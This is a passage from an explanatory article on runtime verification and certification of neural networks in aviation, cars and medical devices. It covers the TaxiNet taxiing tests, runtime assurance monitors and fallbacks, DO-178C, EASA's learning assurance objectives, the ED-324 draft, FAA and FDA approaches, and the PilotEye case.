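# Runtime verification of neural network outputs in safety-critical certification

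## What it means to check a neural network's outputs in service

Runtime verification of neural network outputs means checking a trained network's outputs while the aircraft, car or medical device that contains it is in use. An authority approves such a system once, based on evidence gathered before its release. The network then produces outputs for years, usually when nobody present knows the right answer.

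One example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. A neural network estimates from the picture how far the aircraft is from the painted centreline, and a controller uses that estimate to steer. If the network outputs 0.4 metres to the right, how could a person or device on board know that this is correct?

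Engineers call this quantity the cross-track error. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines it as the distance from the aircraft's nose wheel to the centreline, negative to the left and positive to the right. TaxiNet also estimates the heading error, the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) turned that requirement into a formal specification in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* and tested an early version of TaxiNet against it.

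### A frozen network and new inputs

A neural network is a long calculation in which each layer multiplies its input numbers by stored weights, adds the results and passes them on, until the last layer gives the output. The runway network described in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and sends it through roughly 100 layers with more than two million adjustable parameters to produce two estimates. Training set those parameters by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs came close to the known answers for a collection of example images, so no engineer chose them one by one.

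Training of this kind takes place offline, and developers normally freeze the weights before approval so that the network in service is the one the authority examined. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, mentions an exception, a NASA flight control system tested on an F-15 whose networks kept learning in flight. A frozen network does not change in service, but it can still fail on an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the data its developers used for training and testing.

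Fremont and colleagues showed how ordinary such inputs can be. Boeing gave the Berkeley members of the team the network without describing its training images. They tested it in more than 4,000 flight-simulator runs of 30 seconds each, varying the time of day, cloud, rain and starting position. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the line, they relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the line in the first ten seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

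Some causes were easy to find. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and the aircraft veered off about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. The fluctuations on clear afternoons were harder to explain, since the picture was bright and sharp. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the frame shortly after noon, and the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. Retraining on a wider set of images raised the success rate to 83% in the better of two versions and cut runway departures to 0.6%, though that version still handled the intersection badly.

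These figures come from an early prototype tested under deliberately awkward starting conditions, so they are weak evidence of how a finished product would perform. But the same mechanism would apply to a finished product. The images can change while the network's weights stay the same, as happened here between noon and two o'clock.

### Verification before approval and during operation

Verification has a settled meaning in certification. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) reduce it to ensuring that the specification is correct and that the implementation satisfies it. For conventional software, engineers check the implementation by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and by testing until the tests have exercised the code's structure. A strict measure of this, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests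 in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome on its own.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation of work at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, says more bluntly that the aim is for software to do what its requirements say "and nothing else". Neither method works for neural networks. Nothing in a network's code traces back to a requirement about shadows. Cheng and colleagues point out that a network built on a smooth activation function contains no branches, so a single test achieves full coverage. The common ReLU function puts a branch in every neuron, so the combinations grow exponentially and coverage becomes intractable. Regulators are still writing the replacement. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the first AI rules proposed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) were not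 yet final in September 2026.

Runtime verification is a technique from computer science in which a program called a monitor compares one execution of a system with a property specified beforehand. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) distinguishes runtime monitoring, which works while the system operates, from most formal methods, which work offline before the system is used. A monitor checks only the current run, which is far easier to compute than a proof covering every input in a stated set, but it gives its verdict when the event is already under way.

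Boeing's requirement makes a good property, because it is short and exact. Fremont and colleagues wrote it in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, as

$$\Box(\text{CTE} \leq 1.5)$$

where CTE is the size of the cross-track error and the box means "at every moment". A monitor reads the successive values and reports a violation as soon as one exceeds 1.5. The same formalism also yields a number for how close a run came to breaking the rule, so that a near miss leaves a trace.

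### The missing ground truth

All this works in a simulator because the simulator holds the aircraft's true position. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which studies the same taxiing task, placed a simulated robot at random points on a taxiway and saved its exact position and angle with each camera image. Fremont and colleagues used such values to find the cause of failed runs. They repeated those runs, giving the controller the true errors in place of the network's estimates. Every repeated run met the specification, so the network alone had caused the failures.

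These true values are the ground truth, which an engineer compares outputs against, and they are not available on a real taxiway. A monitor could still evaluate Boeing's property there, but it may have only the network's own estimate of cross-track error. The check is then circular, and an aircraft three metres off the line passes if the network estimates 0.4 metres. The designer cannot simply add a device that always measures the true position, because if one existed, the controller could steer by it without the network.

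So a runtime monitor checks a substitute for correctness, which is a condition that it can compute on board and that its designers believe goes together with a correct output. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm over a correct output or miss a wrong one. Experiments are needed to measure how often these errors happen, and the rate depends heavily on which substitute the designers choose.

### Where a monitor gets its evidence

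*Inputs.* A monitor can examine the image before the network's output is used and raise an alarm if the network is known to perform poorly on similar images, such as early-morning pictures in TaxiNet's case. It can also help enforce the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. How broad to make those conditions is a design choice. This kind of monitor uses an image's familiarity as a substitute for the correctness of the estimate, but a familiar-looking image can still produce a bad estimate.

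*Internal values.* Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor for image-classification networks. After training, they ran the training images through the network again. For each image it classified correctly, they recorded which neurons in a layer near the output were active, which gave each class a set of on-off patterns. They then added every pattern that differed from a recorded one in at most a chosen number of positions. In operation, the monitor warns if a new image produces a pattern that is not in the set for the predicted class. In their illustration, the network labels a scooter a car, and the monitor warns because the scooter's pattern is not in the set for cars.

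The authors stress that a warning always means the pattern was absent from the stored set, and they expect this guarantee to make certification easier. However, the network may still have classified the input correctly. In their test on stop signs, at the most tolerant setting, only about 55% of the images that triggered a warning were misclassified.

A monitor can check a network's outputs against limits, such as by flagging a sideways jump between two images that no aircraft could make, or it can compare the network's estimate with one from another source. Cofer's team compared a centreline network's estimates with those of three conventional monitors. A GPS monitor integrated velocity, a vision monitor found the painted line by edge and pattern detection, and an inertial monitor integrated measured acceleration. A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest confidence. None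 of the three provides ground truth. The GPS estimate had to be reset from the vision monitor when its error grew too large, and the inertial estimate was used only when the others were unavailable. The vision monitor also depends on the same paint as the network, so an intersection with obscured markings would probably cause errors in both.

Cofer adds the option of monitoring the state of the whole system instead of the network: the aircraft's position on the runway, its flight envelope, or a geofence (a boundary it must not cross). This comes closest to checking what a passenger cares about, but it tends to react later because a wrong estimate has to move the aircraft before the monitor can detect a problem.

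The system must then respond to the alarm. In the Collins design, the possible commands were NORMAL, SLOW and HALT. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids needless stops on a runway. To provoke alarms, the team used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka suggest that developers can also treat frequent alarms about unfamiliar patterns as a sign that conditions have shifted and the network needs an update.

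### The runtime assurance architecture

Engineers usually build such monitors into an arrangement called runtime assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, well-assured controller protects a more capable one that engineers cannot fully assure. The standards body ASTM International published its first standard for runtime assurance in 2017 and lists the 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), as active. ASTM wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says parts of it may suit crewed ones.

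The sequence runs as follows:

1. The untrusted function, here the network, produces its output and is normally in control. ASTM's term is "complex function", meaning any function that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance.
2. An input manager checks the incoming data for range, transmission errors and mutual consistency, so that the trusted parts work only with data that has passed.
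3. A safety monitor continuously evaluates the network's output, the behaviour of the aircraft, or both, against a trigger threshold.
4. When the threshold is crossed, the monitor commands a switch, which replaces the network's output with that of a trusted fallback (ASTM's "recovery function"). Exactly one source is connected at any time.
5. If behaviour returns to within the threshold, the monitor may hand control back.

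The threshold has to lie inside the real safety limit, because detection, switching and recovery all take time. If the limit is 1.5 metres and the threshold is one metre, an aircraft sliding sideways at 0.25 metres a second leaves two seconds for all three. ASTM requires the designer to quantify these delays. A tighter threshold leaves more time but causes more false alarms, so the designer should set an acceptable false alarm rate. The design should also prevent frequent switching back and forth, which is a hazard.

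Once the aircraft crosses the threshold, three outcomes are possible. The fallback may bring the aircraft back across the threshold and return control to the network. It may be unable to do that but hold the aircraft safely between the threshold and the limit. Or the aircraft may pass the limit, in which case the runtime assurance system has failed by ASTM's definition.

Safety therefore depends heavily on the fallback. ASTM requires that it use only checked data, have its output ready when it is selected, and keep the system within the limits. It may perform less well than the network, but Nagarajan and colleagues add that it must work safely throughout the range in which the network operates. For a taxiing aircraft, braking to a halt is often enough. A person can also serve as the fallback. Boeing (2025), describing taxi tests with a Cessna Caravan, expected pilots to monitor the aircraft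 constantly, as they do with an autopilot. A pilot looking at the centreline through the windscreen has something close to ground truth, which an unmanned aircraft lacks. The roles can also be reversed. In ASTM's example of automatic ground collision avoidance, fielded on the F-16, the pilot is the unassured function and an autopilot performs the recovery.

For some functions no fallback exists, or none that covers every situation. ASTM deals with this through a definition of coverage:

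$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

Each $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of operating points at which fallback $i$ can be shown, at design time, to keep the system safe or recover the function. Each $D_{M_j}$ is the set of operating points at which monitor $j$ can be shown to detect misbehaviour. The system may operate only at points covered by at least one fallback and at least one monitor. If a point lacks either, Nagarajan and colleagues require the designer to develop a new monitor or fallback, or to disallow operation there.

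This strict rule mostly shifts the burden of proof from the network to the monitor. Someone must still demonstrate in advance that the monitor detects misbehaviour, which is difficult for a camera network because the ground truth is missing. Cofer asks whether designers can find monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network itself. Schweiger and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that certified backup controllers will not be possible for every application. Such backups are realistic where a traditional algorithm exists for the same problem and can reliably judge the network's behaviour.

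### Assurance levels and failure rates

Nagarajan and colleagues say that the monitor and fallback need the assurance level that the network's function would have required of the network itself. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DALs), from A to E, assigned according to the worst effect of a failure. For large aeroplanes, the guidance for certification rule 25.1309 sets a maximum average failure rate for each severity.

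| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft with many deaths | about 1 in a billion |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | about 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major, with much reduced safety margins or a heavier crew workload | about 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | about 1 in 1,000 |
| E | No effect on safety | none set |

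A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Authorities accept higher failure rates for some small aeroplanes, and a slow excursion from a taxiway might rank well below catastrophic. The safety assessment for the particular aircraft determines which rate applies.

The rate applies to a failure condition of the aircraft's systems, while the letter sets how rigorously engineers must develop the parts involved. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not assign a failure rate to software at any level. Engineers build a level A monitor with great care to meet its written requirement, but if that requirement concerns a poor substitute for correctness, the monitor will meet it and still miss the error.

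Suppose a network made a potentially catastrophic error once in 1,000 flight hours. To keep catastrophes to at most one in a billion flight hours, the monitor and fallback together could let through no more than one in a million of these errors.

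## What certification rules and standards ask for

In the European Union, anyone who wants to put a neural network into an aircraft must comply with the Basic Regulation for aviation and the more detailed rules made under it. Aviation authorities also publish guidance on the kinds of proof they will accept. Industry bodies write technical standards, which are voluntary but become very influential once an authority recognises them.

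DO-178C is a voluntary standard of this kind. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it as a way to show that airborne software complies with the rules. The two authorities have not yet agreed on an equivalent for neural networks.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained network

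Under DO-178C, engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If some code is never exercised, a requirement or a test is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

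Engineers cannot trace requirements to a neural network's implementation, because nobody writes its low-level requirements and nobody can identify the weights that implement "detect a red sign". Measuring coverage does not help either, since a single test can reach 100%.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, examined how much of DO-178C a network could still meet. They built a prototype runway-sign classifier, which finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The network takes a 128-by-128-pixel image, draws a box around each sign, and classifies the sign as mandatory instruction (red background) or information (yellow background). Conventional software then reads the text inside the box.

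The assurance level depends on how the aircraft uses the system's output. If the system only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a failure has a minor effect and DAL D is enough. If the system brakes the aircraft after the pilot ignores a warning about a "do not enter" sign, the team assigns DAL C. An aircraft that steers itself by the signs would need DAL B or A.

The team went through the 11 development and verification objectives that apply at DAL D. They required the network to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, handle at least three signs in one image, answer within 100 milliseconds and detect more than 95% of signs. They treated the training images as part of the requirements, because the images specify what the network should learn, and reviewed them for accuracy and consistency. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements so a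 reviewer could see that each requirement had a test. They left out some steps, such as loading the software onto the aircraft's computer, because these hardly differ for a neural network.

Most of the images came from a flight simulator. The team kept 500 of these, set aside 30% for testing, and added about 50 frames from real taxiing videos on YouTube to the test set. A detection counted as correct if the class was right and the network's box overlapped the true box by more than half. The network scored above 99% on the test set, and the team concluded that a developer could meet all the necessary DAL D objectives.

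The score is weaker evidence than it looks. The team divided correct detections by the number of real signs, so false detections would not lower the result. The team also tested the network on images without signs, but scored those separately. The network's first test scores were too low, so the team studied the failures, added training images, corrected faulty labels and tested again until the network passed. EASA warns that returning to training in this way may invalidate the test set and require a new one. The team describes its real-world testing as a demonstration of the concept.

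The network could meet the DAL D objectives because DO-178C treats software at this level largely as a black box. Engineers have to test the high-level requirements but do not have to verify low-level requirements or measure structural coverage. Both become necessary at DAL C, where Dmitriev and colleagues found no direct way to comply. They were still evaluating several substitutes:

- New coverage measures could record which neurons the tests activate and how strongly. Researchers would still have to show that higher coverage makes a network more dependable.
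- Large numbers of simulated scenarios, chosen by statistical sampling, could supplement tests of individual requirements.
- A runtime monitor could record the range of each neuron's activation on normal inputs and raise an alarm when a new input falls outside it.
- Two dissimilar networks could do the same job, so that each needs only DAL D where a single network would need DAL C.

EASA does not currently allow developers to reduce the assurance level for parts within a single machine-learning component, although separate components may have different levels based on a safety analysis.

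### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA replaces the broken chain with what it calls learning assurance. The applicant has to show that engineers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the network meets its requirements and handles new or disturbed inputs. EASA set out the objectives in a concept paper. Issue 02 of the paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, and its worked examples include an automatic taxiing system developed with Boeing.

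Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from requirements to code and up again through testing. EASA adds another V for the training, which makes a W:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the "AI/ML constituent", meaning the network together with the conventional processing of its inputs and outputs. They also define its ODD.
2. They collect and label data, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
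3. They choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the performance measures, and state how far they expect performance to drop on new data.
4. They train the network and compare versions of it on the validation set.
5. They evaluate the chosen version on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W, which EASA calls learning process verification.
6. They convert the network into software or hardware for the aircraft, which may involve changing the format of its numbers.
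7. They check that the conversion has not harmed the network's behaviour, and integrate it with the sensors and the rest of the system.

DO-178C is still useful in the sixth step, because a converted network is ordinary code that multiplies stored numbers. Following the standard can show that the code does those multiplications correctly, but the evidence that the numbers produce good answers has to come from the earlier steps.

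### The objectives for a network's outputs

EASA numbers its objectives, and those for learning management start with LM. Objective LM-04 asks the applicant to quantify how well the network generalises, meaning how close its performance on new inputs will be to its performance on the training data. EASA defines the generalisation gap as

$$G = |E_{out} - E_{in}|$$

where $E_{in}$ is the network's error on the training data and $E_{out}$ is its expected error in operation. A generalisation bound then has the form

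$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

$\varepsilon$ is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate between the error rate on the training data and the expected error rate in service, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. If a network is wrong on 1% of its training images and the applicant proves a bound with $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the applicant can claim an expected error rate in service below 1.5%. The method behind this claim would fail for fewer than one in 100 training sets collected in the same way.

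The bound assumes that the images in service come from the same source as the training images. Shadows like those that probably disrupted TaxiNet could violate this assumption. EASA also points out that the errors are averages, so a pilot cannot use the bound to judge whether the current output is correct. The bounds EASA has seen for large networks are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. Objective LM-14 requires the applicant to check the claimed bound against the test set.

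Under LM-09, the applicant measures the trained network's performance on the test set, documents the result and uses it in the safety assessment. The last step is difficult because the test measures errors per image, while the safety assessment uses failures per flight hour.

The runway-sign classifier needs at least ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If it were wrong on 1% of them, it would produce 360 wrong outputs an hour. A major failure, the kind associated with DAL C, is allowed to happen only about once in 100,000 flight hours. Most of the wrong outputs would do no harm, since the same sign appears in many consecutive images, but the applicant has to demonstrate this.

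In the method EASA suggests, the applicant lists the ways in which the component can fail, such as missing a sign or reporting one that does not exist, and chooses a metric for each. The applicant estimates the probability of each failure from the measured performance, adding a margin for the generalisation gap, and then works out how later processing changes these probabilities, for example by ignoring a sign that appears in only one image. Finally, the applicant looks for parts of the ODD where errors are unusually common, and may have to restrict operation there. EASA acknowledges that connecting machine-learning probabilities with safety analysis is still a research problem.

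Objective LM-10 retains the old method where possible. The applicant tests the trained network against its requirements and shows that every requirement has test cases, much as Dmitriev and colleagues did with their folders. This works well when the requirement specifies the right answer exactly, as when a network replaces a lookup table. A requirement to "detect signs" is much weaker because the only source for the correct answer for each image is a label that a person or simulator supplied.

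EASA adds objectives because an average over the test set can hide local problems. Under LM-12, the applicant checks that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt the outputs anywhere in the ODD, including at its edges. LM-13 covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs deliberately chosen to cause errors. EASA considers formal verification promising for LM-13 but says the methods so far appear limited to local evaluations around particular inputs.

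For now, EASA will accept only applications in which the machine-learning component contains nothing at DAL A or B. It says that operational experience with the guidance is limited and that some of the most difficult objectives have no accepted method of compliance at the highest levels. EASA will therefore not at first consider an unmanned aircraft that relies on a neural network to avoid catastrophe.

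### Monitoring and safety assessment in service

All the LM objectives concern work done before approval. EASA deals with operation mainly in its safety-assessment objectives, numbered SA.

Under SA-01, EASA expects a system to detect inputs outside the ODD and to have functions that keep the operation safe when they occur. Detection is easy when the inputs are a few numbers with known limits. EASA acknowledges that it could be much harder for images and suggests an out-of-distribution discriminator, a component that judges whether an image resembles the expected data.

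A discriminator of this kind monitors only the inputs. EASA asks applicants to consider how each type of failure could be detected, but does not require an output monitor or set a minimum detection rate. Applicants therefore have a lot of freedom, and certifiers have no common figure for comparing monitors.

SA-02 requires the applicant to identify which data the system must record in service. The records should show declining performance before it uses up the safety margin, and whether the original assumptions about the ODD still hold. If an airline with a taxiing system tested in dry climates started flying to Norway, the recorded images should show the change in conditions.

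Under SA-03, the applicant sets measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before the system enters service. For aircraft, EASA suggests using candidate certification maintenance requirements, which are scheduled checks that the safety assessment depends on. It also suggests repeating the initial safety analysis with data collected in service. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for a similar purpose.

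The objectives do not solve the ground-truth problem. A manufacturer can count alarms, pilot interventions and unfamiliar images automatically, but to count wrong outputs, someone has to establish the right answers afterwards, for example by labelling a sample of recorded images. EASA leaves the choice of method to the applicant and expects good practice to develop with experience.

European airworthiness rules already require the holder of an aircraft's approval to collect and analyse reports of failures, report potentially unsafe conditions and investigate them. If EASA finds a condition unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive requiring corrective action. These duties apply whether or not the aircraft contains a neural network. SA-02 and SA-03 add the measurements needed to detect a gradual decline in performance that causes no obvious incident.

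### Which of EASA's documents apply

EASA now has three documents on machine learning in circulation, which differ in status. The agency classifies systems by the human user's role: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works in a team with a person who oversees it, and Level 3 is advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The dates below come from EASA's paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) and its announcement of the newest draft (EASA, 2026).

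| Document | Published | Scope | Standing in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | Published guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed regulation, not adopted |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft, comments closed on 12 August |

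The objectives described above come from Issue 02, which EASA says is not definitive guidance. Issue 02 is not binding by itself, but EASA can refer to it in the documents it writes for an individual certification project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this with several manufacturers and equipment suppliers.

When EASA published Issue 02, it said that rulemaking task RMT.0742 would turn the guidance into general rules and acceptable means of compliance. The November 2025 proposal is the first result. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers, and unsupervised learning, in which they do not. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its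 responses. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Of the documents, only Proposed Issue 03 addresses operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's most relevant guidance for a network with nobody nearby to check its outputs is therefore still a draft.

### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

Since 2019, an industry committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart, SAE International, has been working on a standard that could do for neural networks what DO-178C does for software. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

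The publication date of ARP6983 / ED-324 has moved several times. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave a target of June 2026. By the time of that meeting, a first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more until mid-September. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* moved the target to the third quarter of 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

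The August 2025 presentation describes Draft 7, so the final text may differ. That draft applies up to DAL C and only to supervised networks that do not learn in service. If the safety analysis requires a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard. The draft also leaves information security and human factors to later work.

For model verification, the draft follows a W-shaped process close to EASA's. Developers verify the data sets, the description of the data processing and the trained model against their requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers must check whether the converted network is faithful to the trained one after combining the pieces of software or hardware, because examining the pieces separately cannot confirm it.

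SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software and "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as meeting agreed performance thresholds with an accepted amount of error. These statements are consistent only if "correct" applies to the model as a whole rather than to each output. If the requirement allows 1% of outputs to be wrong, a model that is wrong 1% of the time counts as correct, and a person relying on one of its outputs cannot tell from the qualification whether that output is wrong.

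The presentation sets no rules for runtime monitors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee's 2021 statement of concerns lists operational monitoring among the areas where the uncertainty of machine learning causes difficulty for conventional systems. But the public descriptions of the standard focus on development. A designer who wanted a recognised structure for a monitor and fallback would still turn to ASTM's runtime assurance standard.

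EUROCAE intends authorities to recognise ED-324 as a means of compliance, and EASA's November 2025 proposal already refers to the draft. Applicants who follow the draft gain experience but no formal credit until the committee publishes ED-324 and an authority accepts it.

### The FAA's position

The FAA has started with individual applications. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps existing certification methods wherever they work and begins with low-risk functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. When existing guidance does not answer a question, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in an issue paper, a project-specific document.

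Collins Aerospace used this route for a network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function because it is DAL D and leaves the decision to the pilot. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its ODD, its training data and its test results, and the two sides agreed on an approved issue paper.

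Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that developers can certify machine learning under existing processes. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant. The case is also favourable because the original algorithm can calculate the right answer for any test input, which no algorithm can do for a photograph of a runway. An agreed method of compliance is only a step towards an approved product.

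The FAA's main objection to ED-324 is that it emphasises the development process more than the finished network. The agency wants applicants to write requirements about the network itself and prove that the deployed system meets them. In meetings with industry, it has described the properties that these requirements should cover:

- how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- how the network behaves inside and outside its ODD;
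- the expected error in use, as a statistical measurement;
- the level of confidence in the output, also as a statistical measurement;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The FAA counts any output as intended behaviour if the input is inside the operational design domain (ODD), and as unintended only if the input is outside it. A wrong cross-track estimate on a clear afternoon inside the ODD would therefore be intended behaviour with a large error. A monitor that only enforces the ODD is not enough, because it would miss such errors.

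EASA and the FAA differ somewhat in the evidence they ask for, but both require tests of the finished network and examine training data. A manufacturer may still have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, argue that the cost of doing so could keep machine learning out of aircraft. They want both authorities to recognise ED-324.

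### Road vehicles and medical devices

The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a neural network that interprets camera images can misread a scene even when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones through testing. The standard also covers the period after release, because some scenarios will appear only on the road.

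ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI. ISO can issue this type of document faster than a full standard. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering safety throughout the development and deployment life cycle. SAE's own report covers only verification and validation during development and contains no mandatory requirements. The ISO documents are voluntary too, although a regulator or a car maker's contract can require a supplier to follow them.

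When a manufacturer retrains the neural network in a medical device, the network may improve, but it is no longer the one the regulator reviewed. In 2022, the US Congress addressed this by allowing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without submitting a new application for each one.

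FDA guidance recommends that a predetermined change control plan describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Federal law provides for these plans, but the guidance on their contents is not binding. A manufacturer whose network finds signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The protocol would specify the test data and the minimum performance, and the manufacturer could not release the retrained network under the plan if it performed below that minimum.

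The FDA's approach gives the manufacturer a fixed test for each new version. Like LM-09, it does not check individual outputs, but it makes in-service data more useful because a manufacturer that finds a weakness already has an approved way to correct it. Aviation has no equivalent in Issue 02 or the ED-324 draft, which both start from a network that stays frozen.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. How these duties apply to a product depends on its sector.

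As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to many medical devices, namely those that an outside body must assess and in which AI is a safety component or the product itself. For aircraft and cars, the Act instead amends existing safety laws so that the EU must take these requirements into account when it writes new rules. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the requirements through aviation rules and deal with EASA.

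The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For aviation, the date when the EU adopts EASA's rules matters more, and it has not been set.

### PilotEye

PilotEye is a useful test of these demands in practice. The American avionics maker Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean developed the system, which uses a neural network to find other aircraft in camera images and warns the pilot. They applied for certification at DAL C in 2021. The project has since repeatedly missed its announced dates, and the aerospace company Destinus has bought Daedalean.

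It is unconfirmed whether any authority has certified PilotEye. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of 2025. But EASA's September 2026 conference paper still described AI assistance for aircrew as something industry was exploring and named no approved product.

The assurance level is a more plausible cause of the delay than inexperience with the rules. DAL C is the highest level that EASA will accept at first and the highest that Draft 7 of ED-324 covers, and it is where Dmitriev and colleagues could no longer satisfy DO-178C directly. Inexperience is unlikely because Daedalean wrote a 2020 research report with EASA, which the concept paper draws on for its treatment of generalisation bounds and out-of-distribution inputs.

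EASA's Issue 02 is the best public guide to what an authority would demand of a product like PilotEye. The applicant would have to bound the drop in performance on new images, measure missed aircraft and false warnings on independent test data, and turn both into failure probabilities for the safety assessment. The applicant would also have to set thresholds for performance in service. Missed aircraft would be the hardest to count in service, because a pilot who never saw the other aircraft cannot report that PilotEye missed it.

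## Defining the correct output, the input range and the performance indicators

We have to define a miss before we can count the aircraft that a system like PilotEye misses. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report from a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, uses a similar traffic detector as its example. It shows a camera image in which a helicopter occupies one pixel out of 12 million. The definition has to specify whether the network makes an error if it ignores that pixel.

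The answer depends on how the manufacturer defines a correct output and whether the evaluated input range includes aircraft that far away. It also depends on whether the claim covers each image or the whole encounter, since the network may detect the helicopter a few seconds later. Without these definitions, a certifier cannot tell what the manufacturer means by "99% correct".

### Four definitions of a correct output

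When another program already computes the right answer, an output is correct if it agrees with that program, which serves as the reference function. The Collins altitude network replaces such a program, as do the networks that stand in for large collision-avoidance tables. An engineer can run the program and the network on the same inputs millions of times without labelling anything. But the network inherits the program's mistakes, because an exact copy of a bad recommendation counts as correct. Most tasks also lack a reference function. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to an earlier method that derived a network's specification from human-designed algorithms.

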